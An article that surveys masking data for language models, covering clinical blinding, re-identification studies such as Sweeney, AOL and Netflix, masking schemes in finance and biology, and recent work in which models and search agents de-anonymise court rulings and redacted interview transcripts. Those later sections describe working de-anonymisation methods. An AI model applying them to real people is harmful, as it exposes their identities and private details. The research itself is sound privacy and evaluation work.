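# Whether language models can see through masked data

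## What it means to mask data for a language model

Masking data means removing, coding or altering the details that identify its subject, so that a reader judges only the information given. Researchers have long masked data for human readers. They now also mask it for language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people increasingly use these models to rank, forecast and grade. But a language model has learned from a large part of the public record, so it may be able to identify the subject even after the names are removed.

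In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) asked Claude to pick the 20 best drug targets from a table of 100 genes in colorectal cancer, using only the numbers supplied. One version of the table gave each gene's usual symbol. The other replaced the symbols with codes, so that KRAS, one of the best-known cancer genes, became Gene_088. Both versions had the same numbers, including the share of tumours in which each gene carries a mutation. For KRAS this was about 42%, though one table in the paper has 38%. Cuccarese warns that a frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS.

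It is hard to tell whether Claude recognised the gene. It ranked KRAS first under its own name and fifth under the code Gene_088, so the code hid some information. But in the paper's side-by-side comparison, Claude's reasons for ranking Gene_088 include a mutation hotspot at codon 12 and mutations in a GTPase domain. Both are textbook facts about KRAS, and neither is among the seven features that Cuccarese lists for each gene. That run may have had extra columns, but if it didn't, Claude knew which gene it was looking at.

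### Why researchers blind analysts and judges

Blinding a judge means withholding a fact that could bias their judgement. Clinical trials are the usual model. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, traces the practice to Benjamin Franklin. He blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique, and so showed it to be a sham.

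Modern trials often blind the staff as well as the patients. An assessor who knows which patients got the new drug may score a doubtful case as an improvement. A statistician who knows can choose the time point that most favours the drug, or find reasons to exclude patients whose results don't fit. One remedy, included among the model protocols in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, is to label the groups with codes and withhold the key from the statistician. The benefit of blinding seems real but modest. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of this effect. In the 83 trials that allowed a comparison within the same trial, unblinded assessors produced odds ratios about 14% more favourable to the treatment than blinded assessors did. Pitre and colleagues had moderate certainty in that figure and less in the effect of blinding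 patients and clinicians.

Physicists go further and disguise the results themselves. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015, *Nature*) recall that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new estimates of physical constants fell closer to the published values than measurement error should have allowed. Researchers had probably looked for mistakes while a result seemed strange and stopped once it agreed with the literature. In blind analysis, a computer alters the data, and the scientists learn their real result only when the analysis is mostly finished. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends the method to psychologists and points out that nobody can do it alone. One person has to disguise the data, and another has to settle the analysis plan before seeing the real outcome.

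A language model can fill either of the roles that these methods protect. It can be an analyst that draws conclusions from data, such as a ranking or a forecast, or an evaluator that grades or compares work by people or other models. In a trial or a physics experiment, the random allocation or the offset added by the computer exists only in a key that is locked away, so reading would not help a statistician guess it. The fact behind Gene_088, however, is in thousands of published papers. Most of the disagreement about masking starts from this difference.

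### What a mask may hide

The word "blind" is ambiguous even in medicine. The CONSORT guidance cites a survey of 200 trials described as double-blind, whose authors reported 18 different combinations of people who had actually been blinded. A language model is usually the only reader, so the ambiguity is about what is hidden from it, which could be any of four things.

The most familiar kind of mask hides the identity of the subject, such as a gene, company or person. A mask may also hide the domain or the period. Someone testing a stock-picking model on figures from 2019 would want to keep it from identifying the year, because its training data may include later news about which shares rose. The resulting error is called look-ahead bias. It can affect any test on events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

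A mask may instead cover a label or an experimental condition, such as which patients took the drug or whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. It may also cover the hypothesis under test, even when the condition is known. In one diet trial quoted in the CONSORT guidance, the dieticians knew which diet they were teaching, but the investigators told them and the participants that each diet followed healthy principles and had expert advocates, without naming a favourite.

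Data can be masked in one of these ways but not the others. Cuccarese's masked table hid the gene symbols but named the disease, because the model needed to know what the targets were for. A grader might not know who wrote an essay but still see immediately which of two prompts produced it.

### The main masking schemes

| Scheme | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for names | Swaps each name for an arbitrary label | KRAS becomes Gene_088 |
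| Redaction | Deletes a detail and leaves a gap | "I founded Acme in 2009" becomes "I founded XXXX in 2009" |
| Masking with paraphrase | Removes names, then rewords what remains | "Apple unveiled the iPhone" becomes "a firm presented a new device" |
| Binning or normalising numbers | Replaces exact values with ranges or with positions relative to a group | A mutation frequency of 42% becomes "above 30%" |
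| False substitutes | Replaces true details with plausible untrue ones | A surgeon in Toronto becomes a surgeon in Leeds |
| Removal of column names | Leaves each value with only its position | "Mutation frequency" becomes "feature 0" |

People often combine these methods. In a second test, on shares from the S&P 500 index of large American companies, Cuccarese replaced the ticker symbols with codes and also normalised the financial figures, reasoning that market value and sector together identify most of the largest firms. In another part of the gene project, Claude had to improve a formula for scoring genes. Cuccarese labelled the formula's 22 inputs by position, from feature 0 to feature 21, and hid the names of genes, diseases and drugs from Claude.

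Each scheme requires judgement about what counts as identifying. For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people and then redacted them. They cut a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there, because the name would identify a founder but barely narrow down who an employee is.

Some names also carry information that the analyst ought to have. The ending "-mab" marks a drug as a monoclonal antibody, and replacing the name with a code removes that information along with the drug's identity. If a code such as Gene_088 refers to the same gene in every table, the model can connect evidence across tables, but it can also gather clues about which gene it is.

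### How a reader gets past the mask

Privacy researchers distinguish two kinds of identifying clues. A direct identifier, such as a person's name, a ticker or a gene symbol, identifies its subject by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a table of twelve patients without names, six of them Black and six white. Neither race nor sex alone identifies anyone, but the two together identify one patient, the only white woman. The 42% in the gene table similarly identifies a gene once the reader knows that the disease is colorectal cancer.

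Re-identification, which means recovering the identity of the subject of masked data, can happen by three routes:

- Recall from training. The model recovers the hidden fact from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. It has met 42% next to the name KRAS often enough for the number to bring back the name.
- Inference from quasi-identifiers. The reader combines clues until one candidate is left. Cuccarese's example is a smartphone company worth $3 trillion with operating margins of 30%, which can only be Apple. A reader could get there by elimination without ever having seen that row of figures.
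- Searching outside sources. A model with web access turns the clues into queries and checks its guess against what comes back.

In practice the routes overlap, since elimination needs some background knowledge and a search often begins with a hunch. They are still worth separating because different precautions block them. Switching off web access prevents searching but not recall. Three models that Wen and Li tested without search still named the subjects of 15–28% of the interviews. Using data from after the knowledge cutoff leaves a model little to recall about the events themselves, but it can still reason from the clues. Hindering that reasoning requires removing or blurring the clues.

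### Where the worry comes from

Quasi-identifiers troubled privacy researchers long before language models existed. In the 1990s many American states collected hospital records and released them with the patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and date of birth but no name. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It had the same three details next to names and addresses, so anyone could join the two lists and attach names to diagnoses, provided that few people shared a combination. Few people in Cambridge did, because its five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. From the 1990 census Sweeney estimated that the three details were probably unique for 87% of the US population. Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in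 the US Population* and got 63%.

In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries by some 658,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. According to *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, a filing by the digital-rights group EFF, 175 of the searches appeared to contain Social Security numbers, so AOL had left direct identifiers in. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) identified one user without such numbers, from her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a nearby subdivision and several people called Arnold. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Her searches could be linked to one another because AOL had labeled them all with the same number, which is the drawback of consistent codes.

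Even film ratings can identify a person. Netflix published the ratings of 480,189 subscribers for a contest, and Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied how much an outsider would need to know to find one subscriber's record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to identify 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

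Movements are just as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people and found that four points, each a place and an hour, singled out 95% of them. The figure varies with how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% for frequent callers in Shenzhen. By de Montjoye and colleagues' formula, uniqueness falls with roughly the one-tenth power of resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. This suggests that binning offers little protection, at least for data as rich as this.

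Most of these percentages count people whose records are unique, whether or not anyone has identified them. To put a name to a unique record, an attacker also needs an outside list that contains the same details. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried this with a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found strong matches for two. Language models matter here because they have memorized much of this outside information. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can also work from ordinary prose, where older attacks needed structured data or hours of skilled labour.

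Narayanan and Shmatikov also objected to listing quasi-identifiers in advance, because anything a reader knows about the target can serve as an identifier. Such a list is hard to make when masking data for a language model, since the people doing the masking rarely know what text the model was trained on.

### Why a recognition rate needs a chance rate

Tests of masking usually report a recognition rate, the share of masked items whose hidden identity, source or label the model recovers. This rate has to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of candidates. As Lermen and colleagues point out, a random guess between two candidates is right about half the time. Among 10,000 candidates it is right once in 10,000 tries, so a model that identified 5% of the items correctly would be doing 500 times better than chance.

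The score someone can get by guessing can depend on how common each answer is, as well as on the number of candidates. If a test uses news stories about 500 companies and a fifth of the stories are about Apple, a guesser who always answers "Apple" scores 20% without reading any of them.

Results can also mislead when guessers favour one answer. To check that their artificial interviews were realistic, Wen and Li mixed 50 of them with 50 real ones and asked 30 people to tell them apart. The judges labelled 69% of the real interviews as real, but they also labelled 70% of the artificial ones as real. Their overall accuracy was 49.3%, where random guessing would average 50%.

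A model's recognition rate on masked data should be compared with a matched baseline, the rate of a guesser who sees the same candidates but does not read the masked content. The mask has failed to the extent that the model does better than this guesser by reading the content.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what masking can achieve. Some think careful masking can stop a model from identifying the subjects, because too little recognisable information remains once the names and the most telling details are gone. Others think a reader who knows the public record can still identify the subjects from the details that remain. A third group thinks a mask strong enough to prevent this would also remove the evidence the model needs to make any judgement.

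## The case that masking can keep a model blind

A supporter of masking can accept that language models have read most of the public record. What a model has read affects its answer only if something in the prompt brings it up, and a name does that far better than a column of figures. The argument has four steps:

1. Most of a model's bias about a subject comes in through the name, or through another direct identifier.
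2. Telling the model to ignore the name does not bring back the answer it would have given without it.
3. Anyone who wants a blind answer must therefore change the data before the model sees it.
4. They can then check the mask by asking a model to identify the subject, and repair it if the model succeeds.

The most important part of this case is the check for whether a mask works. Supporters can admit that many masks fail, as long as they can find and fix the failures.

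### What a name adds

Some of the clearest evidence about names comes from a simulated stock market. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents KTD-FIN, a test in which language models trade the shares in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The models see prices, trading volumes and figures computed from them, but no news or company accounts, so anything they write about a company's business must come from their training.

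When Zhu and colleagues gave real tickers to Step-3.5-Flash, the model they studied most closely, its explanations included a good deal about business, such as descriptions of the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and of a power company as a defensive holding. When codes such as asset_0006 replaced the tickers and the dates were hidden too, the explanations mentioned only returns, ranks, volatility and losses. Most of the outside knowledge depended on the tickers, since hiding only the dates left the discussion of brands and sectors in place, while hiding only the tickers reduced it to vague remarks about valuation.

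In another version of the test, the model got a list of identifiers and no market data. It still traded when the identifiers were real tickers, losing 0.16%, but kept its money in cash when they were codes.

However, the names changed the model's reasons more than its results. When Step-3.5-Flash could look up market data, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. Masking lowered the median returns of three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Doubao Seed 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. Claude also traded more than three times as much when it couldn't see which companies it held. Names clearly affect what a model does, but these figures don't show that the models were remembering which shares went up.

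### Why an instruction is not enough

The simplest alternative to masking is to leave the name in and tell the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 scenarios that call for a decision for or against a person, such as whether to approve a loan or give a promotion. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither and used "they". The ninth version shows what the same model would have decided without knowing the person's gender or race, which researchers can never find out about a human judge.

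The two models were GPT-4.1 and a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Christian and Mazor measured each answer in logits, here the logarithm of the odds that the model says "yes" rather than "no". They then took the average distance between a model's answer and its truly blind answer:

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
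| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The gaps are large, since 3.85 logits multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 47, and 9.24 logits by about 10,000.

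The redacted version in the last row is the most telling failure. The conversation included a rewrite of the scenario with the detail removed, and the user asked the model to think only about that rewrite. But the original scenario was still earlier in the conversation, and the model's answers remained far from blind. Removing a detail from one part of a prompt achieves little if it remains in another part.

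On the whole, the instructions narrowed the average gaps between groups, so these numbers don't mean that they made the models more prejudiced. Both models still favoured Black people under each of the three plain instructions. Part of the added distance was a general drift towards "yes", which both models showed when told to ignore race and gender. But individual decisions could go badly wrong. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when asked to answer as if it didn't know. An instruction might therefore help an employer who only wants equal approval rates, but it would not help someone who wants the answer a blind judge would have given.

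Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at this. But the failure isn't confined to hiring and loans. Zhu and colleagues cite OracleProto, a 2026 forecasting framework, which found that telling models not to use outside memory did not stop them.

### Asking a copy that never saw the name

Christian and Mazor's remedy lets the model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself that has no access to the conversation. The model rewrites the scenario without race or gender, sends it to the copy, reads the copy's "yes" or "no", and then answers the user. The copy is blind to race and gender because it never received that information.

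When Christian and Mazor supplied a correctly redacted prompt and the copy's reply, both models nearly always followed the reply. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with any instruction or with none. The models no longer significantly favoured or disfavoured any group.

The models were less reliable on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its messages to the copy, but a third of them revealed the gender through "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's. This suggests that people should write the redaction rules, or at least check them, rather than leave them to the model that needs blinding.

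In a second experiment, on flattery, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two parties, such as roommates who disagree about washing up, and labelled one side as the user's. Both models strongly favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. When it could see the verdict of a copy that was given the parties only as "Person D" and "Person Q", it followed that verdict in 79% of cases. It did so more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it hadn't (76%). So even a perfectly blind opinion can lose some of its value if a judge who isn't blind makes the final decision.

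The experiment tests masking under very favourable conditions. The loan applicants are invented and their race is recorded only in the prompt, so the copy cannot recall it from training. Real companies and proteins are harder to mask because the model's training data includes text about them.

### Taking the company out of the news

Finance researchers met this problem early because they wanted to test language models on old news. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) give the example of a neutral headline, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". A model that remembers the earnings were poor may call the headline bad news, which is look-ahead bias. A model that remembers only that Google did well in 2019 may call it good news. They call this second error the distraction effect, in which general knowledge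 of a company interferes with how the model reads the text.

Their mask works by replacing strings:

- The program takes the company's official name and strips endings such as "Inc".
- It slides a window of the same length along the headline and scores how closely each stretch of text resembles the name, from 0 to 100. Anything above 80 becomes "Blahblahblah".
- It repeats the search with shorter stretches, so that "Costco" is caught as well as "Costco Wholesale Corporation", and looks for abbreviations such as GE.
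- It asks Google's Knowledge Graph, a public database of facts, for up to 20 of the company's products and replaces those too. Otherwise a headline about a new iPhone would still point to Apple.

Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, judge about 311,000 headlines from 2015 to 2022 as good or bad news, with and without the company names. They then simulated buying shares on good news and selling them short on bad. For the years inside GPT-3.5's training data, the strategy earned more with the names hidden, although hiding them should have lowered returns if the model was benefiting from knowledge of the future. Glasserman and Lin concluded that distraction had reduced returns more than look-ahead bias had raised them, especially for large companies, which the model knew most about. After the training period, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

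This is encouraging for masking, since it suggests that a company's name can hinder even a model that is allowed to use it. But higher returns don't show that GPT-3.5 had stopped recognising the companies, and the companies in some of the paper's own examples are easy to identify. In one, the program removes "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but leaves "Halo Infinite", a game that Microsoft publishes. In another, it replaces "AMD" but leaves "Xilinx", the company AMD was in talks to buy.

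Engelberg and colleagues include the missing check in their masking procedure, entity neutering, described in a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile. One language model masks the terms that relate to the company and paraphrases the text. A second, independent model then tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first model masks and paraphrases the text again, and this repeats until the second model fails. The procedure should remove leftover clues such as Halo Infinite, because nobody has to think of them in advance.

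According to the abstract, ChatGPT and other models did no better than chance at identifying the companies in more than 500,000 neutered news articles. For articles the models could not identify, the original and neutered versions got the same sentiment rating more than 90% of the time, and both sets of ratings predicted returns about equally well.

Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. They reason that neutering removes both the model's memory of the future and some genuine information, so memory can account for no more than the whole loss. This holds only if names never make predictions worse. If Glasserman and Lin are right about distraction, removing names also improves predictions. That gain could offset part of the loss, so the true look-ahead bias could be larger than the bound.

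### Codes for a whole portfolio

A trading system needs more than headlines, so later schemes mask several kinds of data at once. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that gives every company in the S&P 500 a code, so that Apple's ticker AAPL becomes STOCK_0026. It also replaces names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" in the news, again using Google's Knowledge Graph. Four language-model agents then score each stock from the previous 60 business days of data. One follows price trends, one reads up to five masked headlines, one looks for prices that have moved too far, and one judges market risk. Other programs turn the scores and the agents' written reasons into a portfolio. The system leaves each stock's sector unmasked and uses it to link related companies.

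From January to August 2025, the portfolio gained about 32% and a fund that tracks the index gained 8.5%, but the portfolio was nearly twice as volatile. The masked agents' scores evidently helped, because the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 1.40 with them and 1.14 without them.

To find out whether this was skill or leakage, Jeon and Lee shuffled the system's predictions among the stocks. The correlation between predictions and later returns, already weak at 0.015, fell to 0.0004. They take this as a sign that the original signal was legitimate. The drop does show that the predictions carried information about particular stocks, but not where that information came from. If an agent had recognised STOCK_0026 as Apple and remembered what happened to its shares, shuffling would have destroyed that advantage too. A test of the mask has to ask a model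 which stock it is looking at.

### Ten models try to break a mask

KTD-FIN includes such a test. Its mask has four settings, which Zhu and colleagues call bright (real tickers and dates), stock-blind (coded tickers), date-blind (dates given as a count of days) and blinded (both). Each code stands for the same stock throughout a run so that the model can track its holdings, and KTD-FIN reshuffles the codes before the next run.

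Masking is difficult here because the models retrieve their own data. They can call six tools, for example to screen the 300 stocks or fetch the price history of one, and a single real ticker in a reply would undo the mask. When a model queries asset_0006, an intermediary program translates the code into the real ticker, runs the query, and converts the result back to codes and day counts before returning it. The returns and volatilities still come from the real price series, so masking does not alter the evidence.

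Zhu and colleagues then tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 masked records. Each record covered one stock on one date and contained exactly what a trading model would be given. Each model had to rank the five most likely stocks and guess the date, the sector and the board (the section of the exchange where the stock trades).

| Recovered | Best attacker | Random baseline in the paper |
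|---|---|---|
| Stock, first guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Stock, within five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date, within 7 trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Stock within five guesses and date within 7 trading days | 1.5% | 0.0% |

By Zhu and colleagues' own baseline, five different guesses among 300 stocks succeed 1.7% of the time, or about three times in 200 records. The best attacker succeeded about twenty times, which is six times as often and almost impossible by luck. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate the mask's effect when they describe the 10.2% and the 1.5% as within a small margin of chance and conclude that the mask cuts the models off from their memory of the stocks.

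That baseline is too low, however. The mask leaves each stock's board visible because the daily limits on price moves differ between boards and the trader has to respect them. All ten attackers named the board correctly at least 99.5% of the time, so a fair baseline should assume that the guesser knows it too.

Suppose there are four boards, as the probe's design implies, and the guesser knows which of the index's 300 stocks belong to each. For each record, it reads the board and names five of that board's stocks at random. On a board with *n* stocks, it is right 5/*n* of the time. Since *n*/300 of the records come from that board, the board adds 5/300 to the overall score. Four boards give 20/300, or 6.7%, whatever their sizes. If Zhu and colleagues drew equal numbers of records from each board, the figure would be at least as high.

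Against this matched baseline, the mask looks much more effective. The ten attackers averaged 7.0% within five guesses. On the first guess they averaged 1.4%, compared with 1.3% expected from the baseline guesser. The best attacker scored 10.2%, about seven hits more than expected, but the best of ten could well do that by luck. The attackers may not have known the full membership of the index, so these averages could hide some real recognition, but there is no clear sign of it. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion about the stocks is therefore probably right, though the baseline they published doesn't support it.

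The dates seem to have been less well hidden. GLM-5.1 placed 16.0% of the records within seven trading days and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.7%, against 1.9% for a random guess. Some of this gap may again reflect a weak baseline, since the records came from only five periods and a model that happened to favour one of them could score well by luck. But the attackers also saw a summary of the whole market, which could reveal the period. Even if every company stays hidden, a model that recognised September 2024 might recall that the index was about to climb by 24%.

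The rate for stock and date together hides this because it counts only guesses that get both right. Gemini's combined rate of 1.5% is close to the 1.3% expected if its separate rates of 8.6% and 14.7% were independent, so it gives no reason to think that Gemini recognised particular stocks on particular days. It also gives little reassurance that the dates stayed hidden.

### Hiding a protein from a biologist's assistant

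Masking may work even better when the model has a narrower job. SeqMaestro (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) is a system for finding patterns in DNA and RNA. Its language model only proposes features, each a short program that measures something about a sequence, such as how many times a certain pair of letters occurs. Simple statistical models then test which features predict the outcome, and the language model does not choose which ones are kept.

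One task concerned PTBP1, a protein that affects how cells edit RNA by causing some segments, called exons, to be left out of the final message and others to be kept. Saveliev and colleagues gave the system the sequences on either side of 883 such exons and asked it to predict whether PTBP1 causes each one to be kept or left out. They ran the task twice with the same settings. In one run, they told the language model, GPT-5.4, that the protein was PTBP1. In the other, they told it only that experimenters had depleted an RNA-binding protein in a human cell line.

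When the description named PTBP1, 84% of the features the model proposed outside the decision trees mentioned it. In the blinded run, 6 of 3,569 proposed features mentioned a protein of that type. Five of those six came in later rounds, after the model had seen which earlier features worked, so it seems to have based most of its few guesses on those results.

The blinded run still found the known biology. PTBP1 binds stretches rich in the letters C and U, and it tends to silence an exon when such a stretch lies just before it. In every small model from the blinded run, the most important feature measured either C and U before the exon or the contrast in "CU" pairs between the exon's two sides. Accuracy hardly differed between the blinded and named runs. Saveliev and colleagues measured it as the chance that a model ranks a random silenced exon above a random enhanced one, so guessing scores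 0.5. With features proposed over several rounds, one type of model scored 0.874 blinded and 0.864 named, and another scored 0.860 blinded and 0.870 named.

In the blinded run, GPT-5.4 may not have known which protein it was analysing, or it may have suspected PTBP1 and proposed the right features without saying so. The second reading remains possible because Saveliev and colleagues counted mentions and didn't ask the model to guess the protein. One of the features it proposed in the blinded run counts the motif UCUU, which it had labelled as a PTBP1 motif in the named run.

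Two other results favour the first reading. A neural network trained on the same sequences, without a language model, also linked C and U before the exon to silencing, so the pattern can be found without recall. And when the language model had to propose all its features at once, with no feedback, blinding lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.03, so knowing the name had helped and withholding it removed at least part of that help. Asking the model at the end of the blinded run whether it recognised the data would have given clearer evidence.

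Testing features on exons that the system had set aside may matter more than the mask. Even if GPT-5.4 had guessed the protein, the system would have kept a feature based on that guess only if it predicted those exons. The test limits the damage if the model sees through the mask, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### What supporters concede

Masking has drawbacks, which its supporters don't deny. Ratings of original and neutered articles agreed more than 90% of the time, but some still changed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that, for earnings calls, the lost information did more harm than look-ahead bias. Christian and Mazor add that knowing a fact such as race can sometimes make a decision fairer, so blindness isn't always the right goal.

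The successes are also narrow. KTD-FIN covers one country's shares and gives the models only market data. Zhu and colleagues hope to add news and company filings, which contain many more clues than a price chart, but they have not yet tested this. The language models they used as attackers worked from the masked record alone. A program with a database of past prices could probably match a price history to its stock at once, so the result would not carry over to a model with such a tool.

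A failed attack shows only that certain models, asked in a certain way, could not identify the subject. A stronger model might succeed with the same masked file, so a mask that passed in 2023 needs testing again. Jeon and Lee are the most cautious about what they have achieved. They call replacing tickers "the minimum safeguard" and claim only that it stops a model from seeing Apple's ticker and buying because it is Apple.

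## The case that masking hides names but not identities

Critics of masking argue that the details left after a name is removed are usually enough to identify the subject. A company's sector, size and recent troubles may fit only that company, and a scientist's account of a project may fit only one published paper. In the critics' view, masking used to work because few readers knew enough to connect such details, but language models can connect them.

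### How many clues it takes

Information theory measures clues in bits. A yes-or-no answer that rules out half the candidates provides one bit. Identifying one subject among *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits, which is the number of times *N* must be halved to reach one. That is about 9 bits for 500 companies and only about 33 for all 8 billion people alive, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates a reader can tell apart.

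A detail that fits a fraction *p* of the candidates supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose a masked news story concerns one of 500 companies and still gives its sector, its rough size and one distinctive event. With invented figures, the count might go like this:

| Detail left in the story | Companies it fits | Bits by itself | Companies still possible | Bits it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes software | 60 | 3.1 | 60 | 3.1 |
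| It is one of the 50 largest | 50 | 3.3 | 15 | 2.0 |
| A regulator sued it for abusing its market power | 10 | 5.6 | 5 | 1.6 |

Together the details supply only 6.6 of the 9 bits required, which leaves five companies. They would supply 12 bits if they were independent, but they are correlated. Software companies are common among the largest, so size rules out a smaller share of them than of companies in general, and regulators bring such cases mostly against large firms. An event unrelated to sector or size would narrow the list further. If ten of the 500 companies had had a fire at their headquarters, the sector, size and fire together would leave just one company about three times in four.

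Correlation between attributes can also help the reader identify someone, because an unlikely combination supplies more bits of information than its attributes would if added separately. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) observe in *RAT-Bench* that a chief executive who is a 30-year-old woman is easier to identify than one who is a 50-year-old man.

A detail in a masked text helps a reader identify the subject only if the reader knows which candidates it fits. Few people could name the ten companies that regulators sued, but a model trained on business news may be able to name all ten. Critics therefore expect a language model to use nearly all the identifying information in a text.

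This is also where the argument is weakest. In Zhu and colleagues' test of Chinese shares, each masked price record probably matched only one of the 300 stocks, yet the ten models showed no clear sign of recognising the stocks. They had read about the companies but evidently hadn't memorised their daily returns. Counting bits sets an upper limit on what an ideal reader could identify, and it takes experiments to find out how close a model comes to that limit.

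### What masking programs leave in a text

Krčo and colleagues measured how many of these bits survive ordinary masking. They took 100 profiles from US census data, each with five quasi-identifiers, such as date of birth, occupation and state, that together almost certainly single out one person. They added an invented direct identifier to each, such as a name or phone number, and had GPT-4.1 work each profile into a medical appointment, a meeting or a chat with an AI assistant. Twelve programs then masked the texts, and GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. A profile counted as identifiable if GPT-4.1 recovered either the direct identifier or enough quasi-identifiers to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

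When the texts stated the details plainly, the masking programs left 44% of profiles identifiable on average, and the best program left 22%. The programs had caught most of the direct identifiers, so most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. When the texts only implied the quasi-identifiers, masking lowered the share of identifiable profiles only from 32% to 28% on average.

Another method, which alternates between attacks and rewriting much as entity neutering does, did far better when given the full list of details to look for, leaving only 2% of the plainly written profiles identifiable. With a general-purpose list, it left 56% identifiable. This supports Narayanan and Shmatikov's objection to fixed lists of quasi-identifiers.

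These people's names were invented, so nobody could have looked them up. The figures measure how often a text still contains enough information to single someone out, while the attacks on real people show how often a model can use that information to find a name.

### An early failure with court rulings

In 2023, language models mostly could not identify people in masked text. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether models could name the people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court, which knew the answers, checked the plausible guesses. The models correctly named one person. GPT-4 was given only the 50 most promising rulings and declined to guess, replying that the person was not in the text.

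The same models did far better on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of the biographies, with five guesses at each. This scoring is generous, because matching a common first name could count as a success, but GPT-4 still scored well above a baseline that guessed common names. It had probably read these biographies many times in training, whereas a defendant might appear only in a few local news stories.

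Nyffenegger and colleagues then took seven rulings whose subjects they had already identified by hand from the press. No model could name any of the seven from memory. GPT-4 named five when a search program gave it extracts from a collection of about 1,700 news articles, most of them irrelevant. The rulings already contained enough detail to identify those five, but the model had lacked the articles. The researchers judged the risk minimal for the time being but expected it to grow as models gained access to search.

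### Matching scientists to their papers

By the end of 2025, ordinary chatbots could search the web. That December, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. An AI interviewer conducted the interviews, and Anthropic redacted some of the identifying details before publication.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, attacked the scientists' transcripts within a day of their release. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, which is an excellent quasi-identifier. One model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An agent (a model that can carry out several steps by itself) then searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match.

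Seven transcripts produced a match with the highest rating. Li compared each transcript with the matching publication and accepted six of the matches. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the speaker because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the speaker down to that group. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The result is therefore evidence about light redaction, which many published datasets also use, rather than about the best masking available.

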